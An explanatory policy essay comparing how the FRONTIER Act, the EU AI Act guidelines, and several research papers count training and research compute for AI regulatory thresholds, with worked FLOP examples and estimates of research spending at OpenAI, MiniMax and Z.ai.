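The last column of the table shows that lawmakers can use one measure for the model and another for the company. The FRONTIER Act counts compute narrowly but development spending much more broadly, including training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, whether or not the work ends up in a released model. The compute count includes any "substantial modification" of an earlier model, but the bill defines that term as a change in how a developer deploys the model, such as releasing its weights, which need not involve any training. The House had not passed the bill by late November 2026, and a rewrite was under way, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

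The narrow approach has an older federal precedent in Executive Order 14110, a now-defunct Biden administration order from 2023. Epoch AI and its co-writers describe the order's measure as covering pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data, which the EU's rules do count. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, instead calls for classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it qualifies as a covered frontier model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. That is closer to the capability thresholds the Forum said it would prefer. If such tests prove reliable, it will matter less how well compute predicts capability.

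### What a discarded branch contributes

A branch can influence a released model without supplying any of its parameters. Suppose a developer uses 10^25 FLOP on each of two branches to compare two designs, then bases its next release on the better one. Without the losing branch, it might have chosen the worse design and released a weaker model. The Forum's wording allows this objection, because information that is not "explicitly" in the final model may still have reached it through the developer's choice of design.

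The best reply is that the lesson can benefit many models. The developer can use the winning design in its next five models, and competitors can use it too if the developer publishes the result. Counting the losing branch's compute only toward the first model would make that model seem to have required more compute than the later ones. Counting it in full toward all five would inflate the total from 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^25. Dividing it equally would require the developer to know at the first release how many models would follow. Readers would not learn more about what any one of the models can do from any of these methods.

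This reply works better for general research than for a failure that concerns only one model. In the case of the unstable run, the abandoned trillion tokens taught the developer to change a setting for that model at that size, so the compute used on them is easy to assign. The reason to exclude them must be that a developer who chose the right setting at once would have ended up with an equally capable model. That justifies leaving the tokens out of a measure of capability, but not out of a company's total for the year, which doesn't require dividing compute between models.

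The Forum's reasoning is weakest when a developer abandons a model but uses it to help train the one it releases, for example by having it write practice problems or grade answers. The released model doesn't contain the abandoned model's parameters, but it has learned some of what that model learned because the developer trained it on that model's outputs.

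## The case for counting all compute that made the model more capable

A broader count would include all compute that made a released model more capable, directly or indirectly, such as the compute an abandoned model used to write practice problems for it. The EU's AI Act largely takes this approach for its systemic-risk threshold, although the Commission's detailed rules depart from it in several places.

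Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold has "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, cumulative training compute covers whatever a developer does before releasing a model that is "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Erben and colleagues explain that the provider of a model above the threshold can still try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and that the Commission can designate a model below it. The count therefore mainly determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make the case.

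In the annex to its guidelines, the European Commission turns the recital into a working rule that providers should account for all compute "that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Commission gives examples rather than a complete list, which it considers unfeasible because methods vary so much and change so quickly. Its wording differs slightly from the recital's. The recital refers to what a developer intended, so it covers a failed attempt to improve the model, while the Commission's rule does not.

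The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It has promised to review them when technology or experience requires it. On 1 May 2026, their official page still offered only the July 2025 text.

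The European Commission applies the broad count only to the systemic-risk threshold. It also treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but for this lower threshold it counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^22 FLOP on private data that took another 4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate. The model stays below the lower threshold, even though the total is 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

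### What the Commission includes

Compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters always counts. This covers pre-training and fine-tuning, including training that makes a model safer. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because safety techniques can also make a model more capable and are often hard to distinguish from capability techniques.

If synthetic data is not publicly accessible, the developer counts the forward passes used to generate it, including those for samples it later discards. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and selects the best 10 for training. The compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all of them to select the best 10. This makes sense if selection improves the data. A developer that generated only 10 samples and trained on all of them would have used a tenth of the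 generation compute, but the samples would probably have been worse.

This rule can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a company has a model with 400 billion parameters write 10 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter for each token:

2 × 4 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

The company keeps the best trillion tokens, adds 9 trillion tokens of human-written text and trains a model with 100 billion parameters on the mixture:

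6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

The cumulative total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. If the company counted only the tokens it kept, the total would be 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Developers can also build a model from existing weights (parameter values), for example by averaging several models or starting from an earlier one. The Commission counts the compute that trained those weights, though a separate rule applies to companies that modify someone else's model. For a mixture of experts, the Commission therefore seems to add up the compute for all the parts, as the Frontier Model Forum does, while Erben and colleagues by default count only the largest.

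Shared compute can be counted more than once when merged models have a common ancestor. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, makes three specialised versions with another 10^24 FLOP each, and then averages their weights. Adding up the three models' full training compute gives 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count the base model once, which gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission does not discuss this case, but it presumably would not want to count the same operations three times.

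### What the Commission leaves out

The European Commission also lists compute that providers need not include, but gives reasons for only some of the exclusions. The table compares the Commission's treatment of each activity with the test Erben and colleagues propose in their study for the Joint Research Centre.

| Activity | Commission's guidelines | Reason the Commission gives | Joint Research Centre study |
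|---|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Count | It contributes directly to the model | Count |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, with discarded samples | The developer needed all the samples to get the selected ones | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Training weights that the developer later merges or reuses | Count | None | Count merged weights, with a shared base once. For a mixture of experts built from existing models, count only the largest. |
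| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | Leave out | It may look the same as other public data | Leave out if other models could use the data |
| Evaluation and red-teaming (attempts to provoke harmful behaviour) | Leave out | It does not make the model more capable | Leave out |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments | Leave out | It helps only through lessons that people learn | Leave out |
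| Training a teacher model | Leave out | None | Leave out if the teacher no longer changes |
| Training a reward model | Leave out | None | Leave out if the reward model no longer changes |

The Commission also leaves out intermediate results that a developer recalculates to save memory, as the Forum does.

Public synthetic data is excluded because a company that collects text from the web cannot reliably tell which pages a model wrote, so it could not count the compute used to generate them. A company that generated and published a dataset itself does know how much compute the data took, but the exclusion still applies. If the generated tokens in the example above had been public, the student would have learned the same things, but its total could have been as low as 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

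Leaving out evaluations follows from the general rule, since a test does not by itself improve a model. But the exclusion covers only "purely diagnostic" processes. If a developer runs a model on thousands of problems to find the ones it gets wrong, then trains it on those, the test runs helped select the training data and would probably count.

Exploratory research is a harder case because it does lead to better models. The European Commission excludes it when it helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", and its examples include failed experiments in generating data. This exclusion is hard to separate from the rule that discarded samples count. Suppose a developer generates ten equal batches of data, each with different instructions, and trains on only one. It could describe the other nine as discarded data, which counts, or as failed experiments, which do not. The compute counted for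 generating data would differ by a factor of ten, and the guidelines do not explain how to choose between the descriptions.

Excluding teacher models fits the general rule least well. A teacher's outputs help a student because of what the teacher learned in training, so the teacher's training contributes to the student's capabilities. If the 400-billion-parameter model in the example was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about two and a half times the student's cumulative total. The Commission excludes only the teacher's training, so the compute used to generate private text with the teacher still counts.

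Erben and colleagues make an argument that the Commission does not. Even if developers published the full history of every auxiliary model (any model that helps train another), it would be exceptionally difficult to work out how much of its training compute had turned into better data. There is also no reliable way to express a gain in capability as an amount of compute. This is a good argument against calculating an exact share, but leaving out the teacher model's compute counts its share as zero, which is almost certainly too low.

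The European Commission's guidelines also exclude the training of auxiliary models such as reward models and value functions, which predict how well an attempt is likely to turn out. The exclusion applies even where the auxiliary model "coincides" with the main one. This is puzzling, because a value function can share parameters with the model it helps to train, and training it then changes that model. Elsewhere the guidelines include any compute that directly contributes to the model's parameter updates, and the Commission does not explain which rule takes priority.

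### Counting what only this model can use

Erben and colleagues start by counting computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model. In doubtful cases, they would count a computation if it either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state. A developer would not have to track minor techniques in detail if they together use less than 20% of training compute, but it would have to estimate the total in two ways.

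The second question is whether the computation belongs to one model or is a general resource. Erben and colleagues compare reusable synthetic data with human-written data. Reusable synthetic data keeps its value after a training run ends, and it is often useful for training different models. It is also hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic data, or which model generated that data.

The test can count some of the compute used in a single procedure and exclude the rest. For Tülu 405B, Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to produce the graded answers, because other developers could reuse them. But the Allen Institute for AI also used an earlier version of Tülu to calculate the probability of each answer. These probabilities are useful only for training Tülu, so the compute used to calculate them counts.

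This approach and the Commission's differ on soft labels. A soft label gives a teacher's probability for every possible next token, whereas ordinary text shows only the token that actually came next. A student can learn from soft labels, for instance, that "lake" would have been almost as likely as "river". Suppose the company in the earlier example already has 10 trillion tokens of human-written text, and uses the teacher to produce soft labels for all of it instead of generating new text. Processing a token takes the same two operations per parameter as generating one, so the teacher again uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

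Erben and colleagues count the compute a teacher model uses to produce soft labels, which brings the student's total to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. They exclude the teacher's compute when it generates reusable text, which gives a total of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, even though the teacher uses the same amount of compute in both cases. The Commission's guidelines instead give 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the text if it is private, and probably the same total for private soft labels. The guidelines do not mention soft labels, but the general rule seems to cover them, and the exclusion for teachers applies only to the compute used to train the teacher.

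Soft labels may not always pass the study's own test. If a finished teacher labels a fixed collection of text, the labels do not depend on the student, and the developer could save them to train another student. The test works better when the student writes the text and the teacher then labels it, because the labels depend on what the student can do at that moment.

For some other methods, the study's total is higher than the Commission's. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces outputs such as images, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to train and run both networks. The Commission would apparently leave out the second network's training because that network is an auxiliary model.

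The Commission's line is the better reading of the Act because Recital 111 names synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. It is less clearly the better measure of capability. Two student models could learn the same amount, one from generated text and the other from human-written text, and the Commission would assign them different totals, while Erben and colleagues would treat them alike. But whether other developers could reuse a dataset does not affect how much it improved this model. The Commission's rule also works better when a developer moves work from training to data generation, since the total does not fall just because the compute was used earlier. That seems the stronger consideration if developers come to rely more on generated data.

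### Whether developers can trace generated data

Before the Commission had finished its guidelines, an industry submission titled *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asked it to remove the requirement to track compute used to generate data. The document does not name its author, but the German parliament's lobbying register shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary filed it, in the entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). Microsoft sent it to Germany's economics ministry on 23 June 2025.

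Microsoft argues that the compute used to generate data has no direct connection to the data that ends up in the final mixture for a large pre-training run. A generated dataset is unlikely to end up in that mixture whole, and Microsoft considers it technically infeasible to isolate the compute behind the parts that do. In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft still accepts training compute as an imperfect measure for now, and notes that providers will have to track it anyway for other purposes, such as calculating energy use.

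The Commission's rule on discarded samples resolves the objection about isolating compute, because a developer that has to count the whole generation run does not need to know which samples it kept. In the earlier example, the company can calculate the 8 × 10^24 FLOP from the generating model's size and the number of tokens the model generated, regardless of which trillion tokens the company kept. Erben and colleagues also point out that there is no fixed amount of compute per finished sample, since developers may keep one response in ten or one in a hundred. A developer that counts every response does not need such a figure.

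This works only for developers that generated the data themselves. A company that buys a private dataset may not know how much data its supplier discarded. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a dataset of graded answers whose makers used 17 models, many of them from companies that had not disclosed their compute. The buyer of a private dataset made in the same way would have little information for estimating the compute behind it.

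The AI Office's April 2025 consultation draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, noted that providers might not know how many samples a supplier had rejected. It allowed them to use reasonable estimates if they documented their method. The final guidelines drop this passage and instead let providers choose any method they judge accurate to within 30%. But if a buyer does not know whether the supplier kept one sample in ten or one in a hundred, its estimate of the generation compute could be wrong by a factor of ten.

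The guidelines also do not explain how to treat a dataset used to train several models. If the company trains five students on the trillion tokens it generated, a straightforward reading is that each student's total includes the full 8 × 10^24 FLOP of generation. This is defensible as a measure of capability, because each student benefited from all the data. But adding the five totals to estimate the company's development effort would count 4 × 10^25 FLOP of generation, five times what the company performed.

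Microsoft's claim that there is no direct connection also has some merit even if the compute can be traced. Suppose two companies use generating models of the same size to produce equally good datasets of a trillion tokens, but one generates 2 trillion tokens to get there and the other 10 trillion. The second company's total is 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP higher, although its model is no more capable. Discarded samples are informative about capability when a developer generates extra samples to select better data, but much less so when the generating model often fails.

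### What changed between the draft and the final guidelines

The AI Office did not mention teachers, distillation or reward models in the draft. It proposed to count activities that were part of the model's training or fed directly into it, and to leave out activities before the large pre-training run. A reader could have argued that a teacher's training counts because it feeds directly into the student's, or that it doesn't count because it normally happens earlier. The draft left this question open until the final guidelines settled it, so it does not show that the Commission once counted teacher models and later decided to drop them.

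The treatment of synthetic data did change. The AI Office's draft did not distinguish between public and private data, whereas the final text exempts public data. The exemption gives developers part of what Microsoft asked for, although there is no evidence that Microsoft's submission led to it. The draft mentioned discarded samples only because they complicate estimates, but the final text explicitly requires providers to count them. The Commission also removed the draft's reference to mixture-of-experts models from the passage on reused weights, and now gives merging, averaging and initialisation as examples. The general wording still appears broad enough to cover a mixture of experts built from existing models.

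The Commission also changed the basis for excluding research. The AI Office's draft excluded research, smaller test runs and the tuning of training settings because they come before the large pre-training run. The final guidelines exclude research that helps only through what people learn from it. The two rules lead to the same result for most experiments, but they can differ when a program automatically searches for the best training settings. Such a program trains many small models, compares the results and passes the best settings to the main run. The draft would have excluded this compute as tuning. Under the final guidelines it could count, because the search can improve the main model without anyone learning from it.

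## The case for counting the developer's whole research effort

An even wider count would include automatic searches, failed experiments and abandoned models, because the developer ran all of them to build better models. Casper and colleagues argued for this in the first version of their paper, in February 2025. The first of their seven principles is to count all the technical costs and compute that go into developing a model. By development they mean preparing data, training models, building the software around them and testing the result. They leave out human labour, operations and hardware purchases.

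### Why narrow rules may shift the work

The argument is mainly about incentives. Suppose a law counts the compute used to train a model but not the compute used to train its teacher. A developer whose model is close to the threshold then has a reason to put more compute into the teacher and less into the student. The reported figure falls, although the developer may have used just as much compute and produced an equally capable model. Even if reported compute is otherwise a decent guide to capability, it may become a worse one once legal duties depend on it.

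Casper and colleagues therefore regard several of the Frontier Model Forum's exclusions as loopholes, including those for discarded branches and results that a developer recalculates to save memory. They would even count multiplications by zero, which chips often perform when a developer switches off parts of a network during training. The Forum's exclusion of recalculated results still seems better for measuring capability.

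The argument is much stronger for teacher models. In the earlier example, the Commission's guidelines give a total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the student and its data, and leave out the 3.6 × 10^25 that trained the teacher. Under the principle of counting everything, the total is

1.4 × 10^25 + 3.6 × 10^25 = 5 × 10^25 FLOP,

before adding any experiments.

The evidence that developers would shift work in this way is weaker than the reasoning. Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose reported cost of under $6 million, they say, left out the training of its teacher model. The example shows that leaving out work can make a reported figure look small, but not that anyone rearranged a project to make it smaller.

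### What the principles exempt

Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind open resources that a developer gets from others for free. If the company in the example had downloaded its teacher, its total would fall back to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. One reason for excluding this compute is that it is often impossible to find out how much went into an open model or dataset. The other is that anyone can already use these resources, so they add nothing to what is widely available. The exclusion helps a regulator who wants to know what a developer has added but, as with public synthetic data, it doesn't make the count a better guide to capability.

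If the exemption covered a developer's own releases, a company could publish a half-finished model, continue training it, and report only the later work. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months. A company that released the teacher four months before the project would still have to report 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such exception. Casper and colleagues also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners cannot stay below a threshold by dividing a project.

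Casper and colleagues also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security risks or training a model to refuse criminal requests, as long as it does not make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues would not exempt safety work because it is hard to separate from other training. Casper and colleagues recognise this difficulty and would require developers to justify each exemption, but by their own reasoning, developers would have an incentive to describe as much work as possible as safety work. The exemption may be worth that risk in a legal trigger, but there is no reason to leave safety work out of a figure for the developer's whole effort.

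Cost and compute would have separate thresholds, and exceeding either would trigger the legal duties. Machine-generated data can be cheap even though it takes a lot of compute, while data that people write is expensive and takes almost none. Suppose the thresholds are 10^26 FLOP and $100 million. One developer uses 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $70 million, mostly to generate data, and another uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP but spends $150 million because it pays experts to write its data. Separate thresholds would cover both projects, whereas a law that required developers to exceed both, as New York's original RAISE Act did with its own cost test, would cover neither. A cost threshold also helps when a developer buys answers from another company's model, because the developer has the invoices even if it can only estimate the compute.

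### Itemised reports and trade secrets

These exemptions and estimates require judgement, so Casper and colleagues propose that each developer produce an itemised report that explains them and that an auditor could check. This may be the most useful of their principles, because readers who disagree with the choice of boundary can adjust the total. For example, a reader who thinks safety training should count can add it back.

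The trade-secret objection to a wide count applies to these reports too, and a later version of the paper acknowledges the burden of reporting and the risk to information security. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, discusses both concerns about AI transparency in general. The group recommends publishing what competitors already know and giving sensitive commercial information to the government. It sees little risk in sharing that information if the government keeps it secure. On the burden of reporting, the group points out that companies already produce much of this information for their own use.

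This seems a good answer for broad categories of compute. A company that reports the total compute it used for experiments reveals little about any one idea. The answer is less convincing for a list of individual experiments, because one leak could show rivals the direction of a company's research, and a promise of good security would not undo the damage.

### What the later version concedes

By July 2025, Casper and colleagues had revised their paper and narrowed its first principle to compute "upstream of the final AI system", but they still criticised the Forum for excluding discarded branches.

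These two positions are hard to combine. The first version warned against counting only upstream compute, and its examples of integral work that might not be upstream included training several models with different setups and choosing the best. Suppose a developer trains three such models with 10^25 FLOP each and releases one. Under the first version, the total is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Under a strict reading of the later version, it is 10^25, because nothing from the two unreleased models went into the released one. A looser reading of "upstream" might include all three, since the developer had to compare them to choose the best. But on that reading, almost any experiment is upstream of every model whose design it influenced.

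The new wording therefore seems to limit the total for one model to work with some connection to that model. Even the first version described basic research as a grey area, because a company never conducts its projects in complete isolation. Dividing shared research among models therefore remains a problem, but there is still a case for counting that research somewhere, and the obvious place is a total for the company.

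### Attaching duties to the developer

Casper and colleagues mention that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models, since two versions of a model can be almost identical. In the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) turn this idea into a full proposal. They compare AI with finance, where products change quickly and American law often regulates the institution, and contrast it with pharmaceuticals, where the law regulates each drug.

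Much of their argument is a list of questions that any compute threshold for models has to answer. If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, do the repeated operations count twice? Does a training technique count if it turns out to do nothing? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it become training compute? They also imagine a model above the threshold that discovers a much better design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. A law would have to specify whether any of the old model's compute counts toward the new model, and what happens if human researchers made part of the discovery.

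Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that these questions have answers, but argue that a law has to choose among many possible ones and that American states may choose differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another. If the law places duties on the company instead, none of these questions affects whether it applies. Epoch AI and its co-writers likewise suggest that regulating organisations would avoid disputes over how to define kinds of compute.

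Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording applies the law to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Covered work is any activity "intended to" develop or train advanced general-purpose models, so failed experiments count. They offer the $1 billion threshold only as an illustration and note that a law could count only compute spending. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent five times that threshold on research compute alone in 2024.

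A company total also has boundary problems, though fewer. The developer must separate research from serving customers, which may use the same chips. It also needs a rule for when to count spending on hardware. Suppose a company buys $2 billion of chips, expects them to last five years, and uses them for research half the time. If it counts the purchase when it pays, research accounts for $1 billion in the first year and nothing later. If it spreads the cost over the chips' life, research accounts for $200 million a year. The sample wording does not settle which method is right, but accountants have long dealt with this kind of question.

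Companies might also divide their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as tests of common control in banking law. They add that few firms can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so such splitting would be easy to notice. Their reply is fairly persuasive for the largest developers.

The worry that a small company could build a dangerous model is harder to answer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published shortly before the Carnegie paper, calls generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable", citing DeepSeek as an example. It also warns against relying on training compute alone. A trigger based on AI research spending is less generic than one based on revenue or headcount, but a developer that reaches the frontier cheaply would still escape it. Ball and Ramakrishnan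 concede that regulating large developers would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they don't have a very good answer for the rest.

One alternative is to define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, though it notes that regulators more commonly use compute, revenue or spending. A law could also combine triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an intermediate step, regulating all the risky activities of any company that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. Such a law would cover some smaller companies, but it would revive the disputes about how to count a model's compute.

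A company's total compute can even help regulators apply a threshold for individual models. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud providers could assist regulators, points out that a customer's total compute is an upper limit for any single job it ran. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 FLOP in all, none of its models can have reached a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so nobody needs to check individual jobs. But a provider sees only the compute used on its own machines, so a developer that trains on several clouds would need to add up the totals.

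Regulating the company also reduces the burden on exploratory research. Suppose experiments count toward a model's total and a developer plans a final run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Another 2 × 10^25 FLOP of experiments would take the model over a 10^26 threshold even if every experiment failed, so the developer has a reason to explore less. A trigger based on company spending creates this incentive only for companies near it. A small laboratory can experiment freely, and a company already far above the trigger takes on no new duties by running another experiment.

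### Research compute as a measure of pace

The wide count matters most to people who want to know how fast a developer is advancing. Suppose two companies each release one model this year and one next year, all trained with 10^26 FLOP. The first company uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP on research and development in both years, while the second increases its total eightfold, from 5 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^27. The second company probably isn't advancing eight times as fast, but a government that saw only the final training runs would miss the increase.

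Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an article from the research organisation Forethought, explains that more research compute should let a developer move faster, because it can run more experiments at once and more AI systems that do the work of researchers. A measure of pace should therefore include the compute that a company's AI systems use to write code or plan experiments. Most of this work is not training, so a count of training runs would leave it out.

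Research compute was slow to appear in the debate about "pacing", or deliberately controlling the speed of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not name compute or any other quantity to measure. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took pacing to mean influencing when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (Fist and Khan) described it as slowing progress towards fully automated AI research. Both definitions refer to the results of research rather than the computation behind it. As late as November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew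 what pacing meant or how to implement it.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published the same day as Leicht's article, does name research compute. It proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for research on making AI more capable, 19% to serve customers, 4% for other research, and 4% for safeguard classifiers, while 7% is idle. The example also gives the fraction of the customer work that the company later trains on. Without that figure, a developer could generate training data while serving customers and never report it as research.

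Larsen and Dean would then limit the share that goes to capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI, by about a year. The estimate depends on how much a cut in research compute would slow progress, which nobody has measured at that scale. Larsen and Dean think the delay would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover without further measures.

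A share of compute also doesn't fully measure pace, because companies keep adding chips. If the company in the example cut capabilities research from 64% to 15% of its compute while its total compute grew about 4.3 times, it would use as much compute for this research as before. So the disclosure would need to give an amount in FLOP or chip-hours alongside the percentages.

A cap, unlike a reporting rule, would deliberately burden exploratory research. It would then matter a great deal whether an experiment counted as capabilities research, and many early experiments could reasonably be classified either way. A company might not know whether a new training method will make its models safer, more capable or both until it tries the method. The classification matters less for disclosure without a cap, which also fits the approach of Fist and Khan, who want the United States to take steps now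 that would do little harm if the risks prove overblown.

Even an accurate total measures how much research a company did, not how much it learned. A better training method can speed up progress without more compute, and a company can spend a year on ideas that fail. Regulators who want to judge the pace of progress would need to compare research compute with changes in what the company's models can do, including unreleased ones.

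## How much compute goes to experiments and unreleased models

Few developers publish their total research compute, so a rule based on company totals would depend on figures that outsiders mostly cannot see. In January 2026, two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange and disclosed their totals. Denain and Wu used these disclosures to test whether OpenAI's 2024 split between final training runs and other research compute was unusual. They found that final training runs took a minority of research compute spending at all three companies.

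| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Release dates of the matched models | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | April 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% |

The final runs cost roughly $480 million, $32 million and $27 million. The release dates start three months after the spending because companies pay for a model's development some months before releasing it. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, Denain and Wu count the base model's training only once.

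The other 77% to 90% is everything left after subtracting the final runs, and the companies' figures don't show how much of it went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research or unreleased models. It also includes models that a company trained and served to customers without a public release, though Denain and Wu doubt that these would change the result much.

### Converting FLOP to dollars

The research totals are in dollars, whereas for most of the models Denain and Wu had only an estimate in FLOP. They therefore turned the chip formula around:

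cost = C ÷ (H × U × 3,600) × price of one chip-hour

Suppose a model's training compute C is 10^24 FLOP, and it is trained on chips with a peak speed H of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at a utilisation U of 25% and a price of $2 per chip-hour. Each chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, so the run takes 1.12 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million.

Denain and Wu did not know the real utilisation or price. They assumed that the companies used Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but moves data more slowly, at a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. They set utilisation at 15% to 35% for pre-training and fine-tuning. Under these assumptions, the run in the example would cost $1.2 million to $5.6 million. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning because it involves a lot of text generation, which uses chips less efficiently than training.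 Their range for it is 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix, and it isn't clear which one they used. Switching from the (logarithmic) middle of the main text's range to that of the appendix's would roughly triple the estimated cost of reinforcement learning.

To combine these uncertainties, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the calculation 50,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. In each run, they applied the same price and the same utilisation assumption to every model, reasoning that both depend largely on conditions the companies share. This was sensible, because if they had drawn a separate price for each model, the high and low prices would have partly cancelled out and the total would have looked more certain than it is.

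### How firm the shares are

MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose compute Denain and Wu could estimate only roughly. They are 90% confident that it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Their median estimate, $18 million, is a large part of what the company spent on final runs. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's 2025 revenue, but revenue is weak evidence of what one model cost to train.

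Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares. That is probably too low, since the research total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on experiments for Hailuo. At the other extreme, if Hailuo 02 cost $51 million and the other models cost their median estimates, final runs would account for nearly half of the research total.

The $5 billion figure for OpenAI is an estimate. Epoch AI took it from press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of the year were projections. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years,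 the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share 8%. If it had not spread the cost, the total would be $4 billion and the share 12%.

The cost of OpenAI's final runs is less certain than the total. Most of it comes from GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI estimated the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000, based partly on satellite images of a data centre), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and the hourly price. The middle of each range, again on a logarithmic scale, gives a cost of about $390 million. The top of all three ranges gives $1.2 billion, which would still be only about a quarter of OpenAI's research compute spending.

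For Z.ai, the error is probably in the opposite direction. Its figure covers fees paid to other companies for compute, but not the cost of research hardware it owns, so the full research total should be somewhat higher than $216 million and the final runs' share lower than 12.3%.

Final runs remain the smaller part of the spending under all of these corrections, so that finding seems fairly secure. The exact percentages are much less certain. They are also shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher.

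A sample of three companies is too small to show why the shares differ. Denain and Wu consider one explanation, that a company behind the frontier can skip some experiments and so puts more of its compute into final runs. Z.ai doesn't fit, because it is behind the frontier but its share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax seems to fit, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, to train on. But MiniMax fits only if Hailuo is included, so the evidence for this explanation depends on an uncertain estimate for one video model.

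### Accounts from larger companies

Denain and Wu hoped that stock-market listings by OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would provide better data. The figures published since then are larger and more recent, but they do not yet show what final training runs cost.

OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024, according to leaked audited accounts reported in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. That total would also cover staff, so it is compatible with the estimate of $5 billion for compute but doesn't confirm it. In 2025, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, TechSpot reported. Much of that $10.59 billion was presumably for compute, since Microsoft owned the data centres that OpenAI had used the year before.

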